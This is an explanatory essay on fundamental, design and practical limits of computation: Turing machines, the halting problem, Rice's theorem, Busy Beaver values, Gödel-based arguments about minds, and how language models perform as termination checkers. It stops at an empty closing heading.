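# Fundamental and practical limits on machine computation, and what they mean for AI forecasts

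## What it means to say that a machine cannot do something

The theory of computation studies which problems a machine can solve by following rules, and how much time and memory the work takes. Some of its best-known results show what machines cannot do. In the 1930s, before electronic computers existed, logicians proved that no general mechanical method can answer certain clearly stated questions. Those proofs apply equally to today's machines.

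People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) say that machines "cannot" do things such as reason or multiply long numbers. Most of these claims are based on failed attempts to get a machine to do the task, but a few have been proved. The difference matters to anyone forecasting AI, because a proof about every possible computer also applies to future machines, whereas a failed attempt may be followed by a success within months. Telling the two kinds of claim apart requires some technical terms, many of which date from the 1930s.

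### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm, which logicians call an effective method, is a procedure that someone can follow without having to think about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists four conditions for such a method. It consists of finitely many exact instructions; it produces the result in finitely many steps if followed without error; a person could in principle carry it out with paper and pencil; and it requires no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication, as schools teach it, meets all four conditions.

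This is clear enough for recognising an algorithm, but proving that none exists for a problem requires a precise definition that covers every possible algorithm. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1936) supplied one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* by reducing what a human clerk does when calculating to simple steps. His machine works on a paper tape divided into squares, each of them blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal conditions. The condition and the scanned symbol together determine the next move: write or erase a symbol, shift one square left or right, or change to another condition. Turing's first example has four conditions and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. In the first condition it prints a 0 and steps right, in the second it steps right again, in the third it prints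 a 1 and steps right, and in the fourth it steps right and returns to the first. Every Turing machine works by steps this simple, but longer tables of rules and an unlimited tape make much more complex calculations possible.

Turing also showed how to write any such table of rules as a string of symbols, and he described a universal machine that reads the string from its tape and computes whatever the original machine would have computed. A modern computer likewise reads its programs as data, though its memory is finite. Because a program can be an input to another program, it is possible to prove things about every program.

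### The Church-Turing thesis

Strictly, a theorem about Turing machines covers only Turing machines. Applying it more widely relies on the Church-Turing thesis, named partly after the American logician Alonzo Church. The thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by an effective method. The evidence for it is strong, because a Turing machine can calculate every effectively calculable function that anyone has checked, and the many formal definitions of calculation that logicians have proposed, including some that don't involve machines, all cover exactly the same functions.

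But one half of the thesis is an informal idea, and Turing thought that every argument for it must appeal to intuition. Some logicians now think it can be proved. Copeland and Shagrir, in a survey also titled *The Church-Turing Thesis*, side with Turing. They argue that the thesis can be derived from precise axioms for what a clerk does, but that nobody has proved that the axioms capture everything that should count as computation.

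The thesis also covers less than people often assume, since it concerns people calculating by rote. Turing proved that his universal machine can compute anything that any *Turing machine* can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Daniel Dennett, among other philosophers, crediting him with a stronger proof, that it can compute anything that any computer of any architecture can. Extending Turing's result to all physical devices requires a separate claim about physics, that no device can compute a function that Turing machines can't, and Copeland and Shagrir regard that claim as unsettled. The counterexamples so far are only theoretical. One is a machine that performs each step in half the time of the step before, so it completes infinitely many steps in twice the time the first step took. In another, an observer enters a rotating black hole while a computer on Earth runs forever,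 and the whole endless run fits into a finite stretch of the observer's time. Nobody has shown that either could be built. The question doesn't affect AI systems on ordinary chips, since a Turing machine can imitate everything an ordinary chip does, though far more slowly.

### Learned systems are programs too

A programmer who wants a computer to multiply can write out the school method. Working from the right, the program adds up the products of the digit pairs that belong to each column, adds the carry from the column before, writes down the last digit of the total and carries the rest:

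- digit = (column sum + carry in) mod 10
- carry out = (column sum + carry in) ÷ 10, rounded down

A learned system is made differently. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies most large language models, to multiply four-digit numbers. They chose the network's layout (six layers, about 4.8 million adjustable numbers) and the procedure for adjusting it, but wrote no rule for carrying. The adjustable numbers started out random. In each of 100,000 rounds, the procedure compared the network's output with the right answers to problems from a set of a million, then shifted the numbers slightly to bring the output closer to those answers.

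The trained network has something like one all the same. Just before it produces a digit, its internal state encodes the incoming carry as a position on a ring, much like a dial. The researchers took that state from one problem and put it into the network partway through another, choosing pairs with the same column sum but different carries. For one of the middle columns, the network then produced the digit that the transplanted carry implied in up to 84% of cases. (The state might hold the column's total and not the carry alone; the test can't tell these apart.)

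Once training stops, the 4.8 million numbers no longer change, and running the network means doing a long series of arithmetic operations in a fixed order. A patient person could do them on paper without understanding any of it. This meets the four conditions for an effective method, so a trained network is a program, and any theorem about all programs applies to it. Chatbots choose words partly at random, but on ordinary computers a program usually generates the randomness too.

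The evidence about what the program does is different, however. One can prove that the school method is right for every pair of numbers. Satariyan and colleagues had a test score for the network, which in the best of three training runs got 89% of 2,000 fresh problems completely right. A score is an average over the problems the testers chose, whereas many theorems concern the *worst case*, the hardest input of a given size. Multiplying 1021 by 1022 involves no carrying, while 5176 × 9739 sends a carry into seven columns. A network that had never learned to carry could do perfectly well on a test made up of problems like 1021 × 1022.

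### The five parts of a limit claim

So "cannot" hides a good deal. A claim that a machine can't do something is complete only when it settles five matters:

1. **Which machines?** One trained network, every network of some design, or every computer that could exist.
2. **Which inputs?** The ones that usually turn up, or all of them, worst case included.
3. **What counts as success?** Always right, right most of the time, or right whenever the machine doesn't answer "I don't know".
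4. **Which resources?** Time and memory, but also layers, training data, money, and room for written working.
5. **Which unproved assumptions?** The Church-Turing thesis is one. Some results also depend on a mathematical conjecture that most experts believe and nobody has proved.

A *fundamental limit* applies to every possible computer and is supported by a mathematical proof or a physical law. A *design limit* is also supported by a proof, but only for one kind of machine, such as a network with a fixed number of layers, and a different design can avoid it. A *practical limit* comes from present methods, data, hardware, energy or money. It can be very hard to overcome, but there is no proof that it must remain.

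Two examples of claims that a machine cannot do something are "this network cannot multiply two 20-digit numbers in a single step" and "no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop". The second concerns the halting problem. In the first, "in a single step" means that the network must give the answer straight after reading the two numbers, without writing out any working, and must produce each piece of the answer in one pass through its layers.

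| | Multiplying in a single step | Telling whether any program stops |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | One trained network | Every Turing machine |
| Inputs | Pairs of 20-digit numbers | Every program, with every input |
| Success | Every digit right (on how many problems?) | A correct yes or no, every time |
| Resources | One pass per piece of the answer, no written working | Unlimited time and memory |
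| Assumptions | The failure comes from the design, not the training | None for Turing machines; for all devices, the physical claim above |

The multiplication claim can fail in nearly every row. Letting the network write out intermediate steps removes the difficulty, at least for shorter numbers. Satariyan and colleagues' network reached 100% on four-digit problems this way within 13,000 rounds of training. Changing the training can also be enough. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found that ordinary training on questions and answers left a transformer below 1% on four-digit multiplication, and that a larger one with twelve layers did no better. They then trained a two-layer network on examples with the working written out, deleting a little more of the working at each stage until only the question and the answer remained. That network got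 100% without writing out any working. Satariyan and colleagues made a smaller change, putting a space between the digits. Accuracy without written working went from 1% to 89%, though the 1% comes from one training run and the other two runs with spaces reached 80% and 78%.

Multiplying twenty-digit numbers is harder than multiplying four-digit numbers, because the middle column adds up twenty products instead of four. Still, *Predicting Multiplication with GPT-2*, an online demonstration, applies the same gradual deletion to GPT-2, a small early language model, which then predicts the product of two large numbers directly.

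If "this network" means these exact 4.8 million numbers, with no retraining allowed, then the claim is a test result about one object, possibly true but of little use to a forecaster. A claim about a whole design is more interesting, and Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved one in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*. They showed that if a transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores each internal number in a small, fixed number of bits, then to multiply without written working, its width must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the numbers (faster than the square of the length, the cube, or any other fixed power). Roughly, this is because a unit with so few bits cannot hold the intermediate sums. If the number of bits may grow slowly, with the logarithm of the input's length, then a width proportional to the square of the length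 is enough. They treat ordinary 32-bit arithmetic as a reasonable approximation of this second case.

That is a design limit, and a modest change in how the machine stores numbers removes it. The theorem also doesn't prove the claim about twenty digits, because it guarantees only that a network of the restricted kind fails at some length, without specifying which. There are fewer than 10⁴⁰ possible problems at exactly twenty digits, so an impractically large network could store all the answers in a table. Any limit at a fixed length therefore depends on how big the network is allowed to be.

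The halting claim is much harder to overturn. More chips would not help, because a Turing machine already has unlimited time and tape, and neither would more training data, because the proof covers every program, including learned ones. A working black-hole computer would escape the theorem because it would be a different kind of machine. Otherwise, the only option is to change the inputs or the standard of success, which makes the task easier but does not refute the theorem. For example, a program can correctly determine whether many particular programs halt and answer "I don't know" for the rest, which is often enough in practice.

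### Ceilings and delays

If a fundamental limit rules something out for every possible computer, a forecaster can assign zero probability to a machine doing exactly that thing at any date. A practical limit affects when a machine will do something, and the size of the effect depends on effort, money and luck. For example, the 2025 multiplication result needed a different training schedule, and the 2026 result needed a space character. For a design limit, the forecaster has to guess whether developers will keep using the design.

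A practical limit is easy to mistake for a fundamental one. In the 2025 work, the network that succeeded was also a small transformer, and the training method made the difference. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, the university's own account of the work, describes that method. But it also describes a model without the means to store intermediate results as stuck "no matter how long it trains or how large it scales", which a quick reader could take to mean a fundamental limit.

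*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) goes further, concluding that a six-layer transformer cannot represent a sum of up to nine terms at once. Its network of about 10.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. The written steps had correct single-digit products but a mistake at the end, where the format required such a sum. The conclusion may be right, but a failed training run can't establish it, because the right settings may exist without training having found them. By the same reasoning, the six-layer network that scored 1% without spaces would also have seemed incapable.

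The opposite mistake is to treat a real limit as an engineering problem. Suppose a company keeps its network at a fixed depth and a few bits per number, and expects further training to make it multiply numbers of any length in a single step. The theorem of Feng and colleagues covers every possible setting of that network's adjustable numbers, so no amount of training will work. The company has to change the precision or the design, or let the network write out its working. No such change gets around the halting problem, so no vendor can deliver a tool that correctly tells, for every program, whether it will stop, and never answers "I don't know".

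## Problems that no program can solve in every case

The proof that no such tool can exist fits on half a page. Anyone who runs a program and sees it stop has solved the halting problem for that program. But a program that is still running after a year may stop later or never, and watching it for longer may not settle which. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a language model for code, similarly points out that, when models are trained on records of programs running, no finite record can show that a program runs forever.

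A checker therefore has to reason about the program as well as run it. Turing's 1936 paper contains the argument that no way of doing this is right every time, which makes the halting problem *undecidable*: no program answers it correctly on every input. (Turing's own version asked whether a machine would go on printing digits forever. The version below is a later simplification of the same idea.)

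### The proof

Suppose someone has written a perfect checker called `halts`. Given any program `p` and any input `x`, it returns "yes" if `p` stops when run on `x` and "no" if it doesn't, and it always returns one or the other. Anyone who has this checker can use it to write one more program:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) = "yes":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

This program takes the text of a program `p`, uses the checker to find out what `p` would do when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. A program can take its own text as input, just as a spell-checker can check the file that contains its own code.

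When `contrary` runs on its own text, the checker must answer "yes" or "no", and either answer is wrong. If it answers "yes", meaning that `contrary` will stop, `contrary` loops forever. If it answers "no", `contrary` stops. The argument's only assumption was that a perfect checker exists, so that assumption must be false.

The argument doesn't depend on how `halts` works or how long it takes, so it also applies to learned checkers. For any actual checker, the same construction produces a specific program that the checker fails on, but that program has to contain the whole checker. For a checker based on a large language model, the program would consist of the entire model and a few extra lines of code, which nobody encounters in ordinary work.

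Strictly, the theorem applies only to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so it has finitely many possible states. If it returns to an earlier state with no new input, it will repeat itself forever, and a large enough second computer could detect the repetition. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so this method is of no practical use.

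### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from whether a program stops to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on the program's behaviour, not its code, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

Take the question of whether two programs do the same thing. Choose any program `p` and input `x`, and write these two:

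```
double(n):
    return 2 × n

suspect(n):
    run p on x
    return 2 × n
```

If `p` stops on `x`, `suspect` then doubles its input, as `double` does. If `p` never stops, `suspect` never returns anything. So the two programs do the same thing only if `p` stops on `x`, and a tool that could always compare two programs correctly would solve the halting problem. The same trick of putting an unknown program in front of a known one works for other properties too. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) mentions two that matter to people who check software: whether a program can ever reach a forbidden line, and whether it ever misuses memory.

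The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text alone, such as whether it contains the word "while", or questions with a time limit. One can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

### How soon the difficulty starts

Programs less contrived than `contrary` also cause trouble. The Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, can be used to check how small a program can be and still be hard. They are defined using Turing machines that have *n* states (internal conditions), write only 0s and 1s, and start on a tape full of 0s. Some of these machines run forever. S(*n*) is the number of steps taken by the longest-running machine that stops.

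Anyone who knew S(*n*) could tell whether any machine of that size halts by running it for S(*n*) steps. If it is still going after that, it will never stop. A program that computed S(*n*) for every *n* would therefore solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, which is also undecidable. So no such program exists, though people can still work out individual values. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

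The fifth Busy Beaver value took decades to determine. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody knew whether another machine ran longer before stopping. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that none does. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines. The collaboration, mostly volunteers without academic posts, reduced the number they had to check to 181,385,789 by filling in a machine's rules only when the machine reached them and by ignoring machines that differ only in the names of their states.

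They then ran a series of programs called deciders on each machine, each of which returns "halt", "non-halt" or "unknown". Most of the deciders prove that a machine never stops by finding a suitable set of configurations (the tape's contents, the machine's position and its state). The set must include the starting configuration, no step can lead out of it, and the machine must not stop in any configuration inside it. The simplest case is a machine that only moves right over 0s.

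The deciders left thirteen machines unsettled, and each needed its own proof. One enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. The proof for another takes up a whole paper, *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024). Allen Brady, who had proved the value for four states, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value for five, but in 2024 Coq, a program that checks formal proofs line by line, verified the complete result. Volunteers finished translating it for a second proof checker, Lean, in July 2026 with help from Anthropic's model Claude, according to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026).

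One machine with six states, and so at most twelve rules, is known to stop after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. This number is a tower of powers of two (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on). The number of 2s in the tower is itself the value of a smaller tower of 2s that is 65,536 levels high.

The harder obstacle is a six-state machine called Antihydra. It starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It stops only if, at some point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A rough estimate puts the chance of this at less than one in 10^224,000,000, but nobody can prove that it never happens. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult question about a similar rule, and Blanchard and colleagues know of about a dozen other six-state machines of comparable difficulty.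 They predict, partly as a joke about Brady's prediction, that nobody will ever prove S(6).

That prediction is unproven. The undecidability of the halting problem guarantees only that no single method will find S(*n*) for every *n*, which doesn't rule out finding S(6). The prospects are worse for larger machines. One 25-state machine stops only if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is false. One 748-state machine stops only if the usual axioms of set theory contradict each other, so by Gödel's incompleteness theorem those axioms, if consistent, cannot settle S(748).

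The list of open six-state machines is getting shorter. BusyBeaverWiki, the volunteers' own site, listed 1,326 at the end of 2025, 999 on 31 August 2026 and 608 on 30 October. The site posts these lists without independent checks. In the count of 608, each group of machines with linked answers is counted once; BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives 1,303 without that grouping. The same page credits AI systems with a good deal of help on the last thousand cases. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* for August reports that a contributor known as mxdys used a language model that month to produce proofs for 20 machines, and that reviewers had so far confirmed two of them.

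Better-checked evidence comes from machines with two states and five symbols, where OpenAI's GPT-6 and an AI prover called Aristotle produced proofs for 22 open machines. A separate formal check confirmed all 22 by 3 November. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* for September records a social-media user's more dramatic claim to have used GPT-6 Astra to shrink the 748-state machine's successors to 256 states. That claim is still unconfirmed, and the formal check is in progress.

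### What the theorem does not rule out

The volunteers' deciders were useful because they could return "unknown". If the checker in the proof is allowed to do this too, the contradiction disappears. Suppose it returns "unknown" when `contrary` runs it on `contrary` itself. Then `contrary` goes to its last line and stops, and the checker has made no mistake. The checker's author now knows that `contrary` stops and can add that answer as a special case. The improved checker will have a `contrary` program of its own, which can be handled the same way. These improvements can continue forever, so there is no best possible checker and none that decides every case.

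Of course, a checker that always answered "unknown" would never be wrong either. What matters is how often it has to.

A checker can also do better by accepting only some kinds of program. A program always stops if the number of rounds in each loop is fixed before that loop starts. For other loops, checkers look for a quantity that falls in each round and cannot fall forever, like `y` in "while `y` is above 0, subtract 1 from `y`". To prove that a program can run forever, they look for a cycle it can never leave. The loop "while `x` is even, add 2 to `x`" has such a cycle, because adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. Many everyday programs consist largely of loops about this simple.

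Another option is to accept some mistakes. The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A checker that always answers "yes" or "no" must in fact be wrong about infinitely many programs, because if it were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would make it perfect. But the programs it gets wrong could still include only a tiny share of the programs that people write, and the theorem doesn't establish how large that share is.

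The same limits apply to a human programmer reading code, if people can compute only what a Turing machine can. Programmers have never been able to guarantee a correct answer for every program, but they still find many infinite loops.

### Language models as termination checkers

Software engineers have built termination checkers for decades, and an annual competition, SV-COMP, compares them. Sultan and colleagues gave five language models the termination problems from its 2025 edition, which consist of 2,328 C programs. Of these, 65.6% stop on every input, and the rest run forever on at least one. The programs range from tiny examples to nearly 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) and average about 6,000.

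For each program, a model could answer that it always stops, that it can run forever, or that it didn't know. If it answered that the program can run forever, it also had to supply a "witness", a diagram of the program's steps containing an endless cycle, which an existing tool called UAutomizer then checked. The competition's scoring is deliberately lopsided, because missing an infinite loop is the more dangerous mistake:

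| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "Always stops", correct | +2 |
| "Can run forever", correct, with a valid witness | +1 |
| "Can run forever", correct, without a valid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "Can run forever", wrong | −16 |
| "Always stops", wrong | −32 |

Under these rules, answering "always stops" raises the expected score only if that answer has a more than 94% chance of being right. So the researchers added a way for the models to abstain. They generated 20 answers to each problem, drew ten at random, and ignored any that gave no verdict. If the remaining answers all agreed, the researchers accepted their verdict. Otherwise, they recorded "unknown". They repeated the random draw 100 times and averaged the scores.

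| | One answer | Ten that must agree | Problems left as "unknown" with ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 8% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 30% |

The maximum score was 4,079. The competition's winner, a specialised tool called PROTON, scored 3,685, and UAutomizer came second with 3,334. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would therefore have taken second and third place, using a general prompt and no training for the task. With one answer per problem instead of the agreement rule, neither model would have beaten UAutomizer. Qwen3-32B gained more than 2,600 points just from giving no answer when its attempts conflicted.

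The ranking is less certain than the scores make it look. The formula weights four categories of problem equally, and one has only 34 programs. One wrong answer of "always stops" in that category would lower a score by about 550 points, over three times the gap between GPT-5 and PROTON. The models also ran under different conditions from the competition entrants, and the costs are hard to compare.

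The models' proofs are a larger weakness. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program could run forever, its witness was valid only 41% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well. Most of the rejected witnesses had the right format but described the program wrongly. The 41% figure is probably a little low, since the competition accepts a witness if any of several tools approves it and the researchers used only one. Program length also matters. On 40 short programs, Claude's witnesses were right on the first try 80% of the time. The rate rose to 87% when the researchers asked instead for a formula describing exactly which inputs cause the endless loop. On 40 programs with more complicated arithmetic, it was 77%.

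The models did not have to supply a proof when they answered "always stops." Those answers earn the most points, and a user can judge them only by the model's track record.

All the models also did worse on longer code. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly said would always stop averaged about 13,500 tokens, compared with 4,400 for those it correctly said would always stop. Its errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once. It failed on 15% of those, but made almost no errors on ordinary loops and recursion. Sultan and colleagues don't claim that length itself causes the errors, since long programs tend to be complicated in other ways.

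The researchers think it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers, although the problems have been public for years. Their best evidence is the formula test, because its answers weren't online. They also found that renaming functions and variables made no difference, but they tested this on a separate set of problems. That set came from the work on CWM, which had tested CWM and Qwen3 on Python translations of termination problems and found both right about 94% of the time when they reasoned before answering.

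No one seems to have repeated the SV-COMP test with 2026 models. The Busy Beaver proofs suggest that newer systems are better at producing proofs that a separate program accepts, which the 2025 models did badly. But those proofs were selected successes on tiny machines, often with a skilled person choosing the problems, so we can't tell from them how a newer model would do on 13,000 tokens of C code.

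Benchmarks like SV-COMP also can't measure performance on problems that nobody has solved. Each SV-COMP problem comes with a correct answer, so the set can't include a program like Antihydra, which nobody has proved either halts or runs forever.

The theorem rules out a perfect checker in any year, but it doesn't help forecast whether a language model will win the termination category in 2027. Any finite set of programs has a correct list of answers, so undecidability doesn't prevent a checker from scoring 100% on a benchmark or settling all of a company's code. Sultan and colleagues think the real test is everyday use on large codebases, where new programs keep arriving and engineers need to rely on the answers.

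## Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds outdo machines

Human programmers face the same limits as termination checkers only if people can compute no more than a Turing machine can. Some philosophers and mathematicians have argued that people can do more. They rely mainly on the first incompleteness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### The theorem

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which have a precise language, a stock of axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof in such a system. It is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, as B follows from "A" and "if A, then B". Mathematicians don't write their papers this way, but they generally expect that someone could expand a correct proof into such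 a list.

The theorem is that any consistent, effectively axiomatised formal system containing enough arithmetic has a statement in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove.

All three conditions matter. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it is complete but useless. "Effectively axiomatised" means a program can tell whether any given statement is an axiom. Taking every truth of arithmetic as an axiom would give a complete system, but no program could tell which statements are its axioms. "Enough arithmetic" means a few basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers. Arithmetic with addition alone falls short of this, and it has a complete set of axioms.

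The proof depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel first gave every statement and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Checking a proof is mechanical, so "number *n* is the code of a proof of statement *m*" becomes a fact of arithmetic, which the system can confirm or refute for any particular *n* and *m*. He then built a sentence G that is true exactly when no number is the code of a proof of G. (The trick is to take a formula with a gap in it and fill the gap with the formula's own code number.)

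Suppose the system could prove G. That proof would have a code number, and the system could confirm that this number encodes a proof of G, which would disprove G. So a consistent system can't prove G. This means no number encodes a proof of G, so G is true. To show that the system can't disprove G either, Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a more complicated sentence for which consistency is enough.

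The halting problem also shows why the axioms must leave gaps. If one set of true axioms settled every question about whether a program stops, a program could answer all of them by searching through the proofs.

Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent system with slightly more arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, matters even more for the argument about minds. Such a system can carry out the reasoning above, and so prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which the first theorem rules out.

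### The argument that people can do more

Turing discussed this argument, which he called the mathematical objection, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which also proposed testing a machine by whether its typed answers pass for a person's. For any question-answering machine, someone can construct a question that it will get wrong or never answer. His example was a question that describes a suitably chosen machine and asks whether that machine will ever answer "yes" to any question.

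Turing accepted the limit on machines, but replied that nobody had proved the human intellect was free of it. He pointed out that people often give wrong answers too. He added that a person who catches out one machine has beaten only that machine, and another may be cleverer.

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that no machine could be a complete model of his mind. The statements of arithmetic that a given machine can produce form a formal system. If that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine can never produce as true, but Lucas claimed that he could see it was true by following Gödel's reasoning. He could repeat the argument for any other machine, so he didn't need a single sentence that no machine could produce.

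The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians don't discover truths by following any algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning that it never produces a false statement. If brains obey the known laws of physics, a computer could in principle simulate one. Penrose therefore proposed that an undiscovered theory combining quantum mechanics and gravity would include a process that no computer can simulate. In the second book he suggested that this process takes place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells. The brain would then be a physical device that outdoes Turing machines, but nobody has found such a device in a brain or anywhere else.

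### The main replies

Hilary Putnam published what may be the most damaging reply in *Minds and Machines* in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. Lucas can prove that if a machine is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, but the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the Gödel sentence is true, Lucas has to know that the machine is consistent, and it is hard to see how he could know this about a machine as complicated as a human mind.

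Mathematicians have been wrong about consistency in much simpler cases. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic on a handful of axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), Paul Benacerraf concluded that the argument shows at most that either he is not a Turing machine or he is one and can't find out which. The second possibility is odd, but it is compatible with minds being machines. A person could be running a program that nobody, including that person, can identify and prove consistent.

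If the argument works, it also proves too much. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered Lucas a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true, and everyone else can assert it without trouble. By the reasoning of Lucas's argument, everyone else would then have a kind of mathematical insight that Lucas lacks, which few people would accept.

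*Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) points out that Gödel's own argument about minds assumed that human reasoning is infallible when people actively make decisions. Lucas admitted that people contradict themselves, but regarded the contradictions as mistakes because people withdraw them when they notice them. A machine can do the same. Its statements over the years would then be a changing collection that includes some false ones, and Gödel's theorem doesn't limit which truths such a collection may contain. Turing argued in a 1947 lecture that the theorems apply to machines that never make mistakes, and that nobody should expect an intelligent machine to be infallible.

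A program can also add G as a new axiom, just as a person who sees that G is true can. The new system has its own Gödel sentence, which the program can add as well. If a fixed program controls the whole process, the result is one larger formal system, and Gödel's theorem applies to that system too. In 1939 Turing studied what happens when the additions continue past infinitely many stages. He found that the resulting systems can prove every true statement of the form "this program never stops", if somebody chooses the right route through the stages. But choosing the route is as hard as working out whether the statement is true, and there is no sign that people can do this reliably.

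*Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) separates choosing assumptions from proving things with them. Lucas and Penrose compare a machine that can only prove things from given assumptions with a human who can also choose the assumptions. Humans and machines can both make mistakes when choosing assumptions, and the theorem doesn't stop a machine from trying.

Penrose's 1994 book has a subtler argument that avoids some of these replies. Suppose that I am a certain formal system F, and that I know my reasoning is sound. Then I can conclude that F together with the assumption "I am F" is also sound, and so accept this enlarged system's Gödel sentence. But the enlarged system was meant to contain everything I could conclude from that assumption, and it can't prove that sentence. So, Penrose argued, I am not F. David Chalmers, in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), thought this was the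 best version of the argument but rejected the premise that I know my reasoning is sound. He argued that this premise leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not I am a machine.

The logician Solomon Feferman, like Penrose, doubted that the mind is a computer. But in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) he found several errors in Penrose's logic, and he didn't think that repairing them would save the argument.

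### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A recent theorem revives part of the old argument in a form that avoids most of these objections. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, which appeared at the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), proved that no AI system can have all three properties in their title. They consider systems that either answer a question or abstain, and define the properties as follows:

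- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance above zero of solving it.

The main example is checking whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they stop on every input. For a system A that always gives a verdict or abstains in finite time, the troublesome program is `goedel_program`, which is `contrary` with A as the checker. It loops forever if A calls it well-behaved and stops otherwise. As before, an accurate A has to abstain, and the program then stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this reasoning to prove that the program is well-behaved, and so solve a problem that A can't.

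A might run forever or answer differently on different runs, so the full version of the program doesn't call A. Instead, it takes as input a program P and a written record, and checks that the record shows a possible run of A on P ending in the verdict "well-behaved". It runs P on that same input only if the check succeeds, and then returns something different from P's output. If A is accurate, every P that passes the check will stop, so the full program always stops too. But if any run of A ever called the full program well-behaved, someone could give the program its own text and the record of that run, and its output would have to differ from itself, which is impossible.

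The result extends to planning and to other properties of programs, such as whether a program ever enters a harmful state. A similar result holds with a time limit, even though the question is then decidable, because a checker could run the program until the limit. For any limit of T steps, there is a program with a short proof that it won't stop within T steps. An accurate, trusted system must still answer "don't know" about that program unless it runs for almost T steps itself.

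What the theorem rules out depends heavily on how it defines "trust". The human proof assumes that A is accurate, which fills the gap Putnam identified, but the definition doesn't require anyone to have good grounds for that assumption. The proof also doesn't use anything special about humans. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could solve A's problem as easily as a person could, and would have an unsolvable problem of its own. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general.

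One of the relaxations tested, replacing accuracy with calibration, doesn't help. Calibration here means that when the system outputs "halts" with some probability, the program's true chance of halting must be within 0.25 of that probability. Some program still provably halts with probability at least 0.99, yet a calibrated system that always finishes must abstain on it every time.

They allow that looser definitions could be compatible, but don't list any. The proof suggests that removing the requirement of trust can remove the conflict. For example, a program could search through every proof from the usual axioms of set theory and report what it finds. If those axioms are sound, the program is accurate and matches any human who uses only those axioms. It falls behind only when the human also assumes that the program is never wrong.

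Without accuracy, human-level reasoning in this sense is trivial, because a coin flip between "well-behaved" and "not well-behaved" has an even chance, and so a chance above zero, of being right about any program. A company could ask for something more useful, such as a system that is right about 99.9% of the programs its engineers write and does at least as well as they do on average. The theorem doesn't rule out such a system, because the proof that `goedel_program` stops no longer works if A may sometimes be wrong.

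### What machines now do in mathematics

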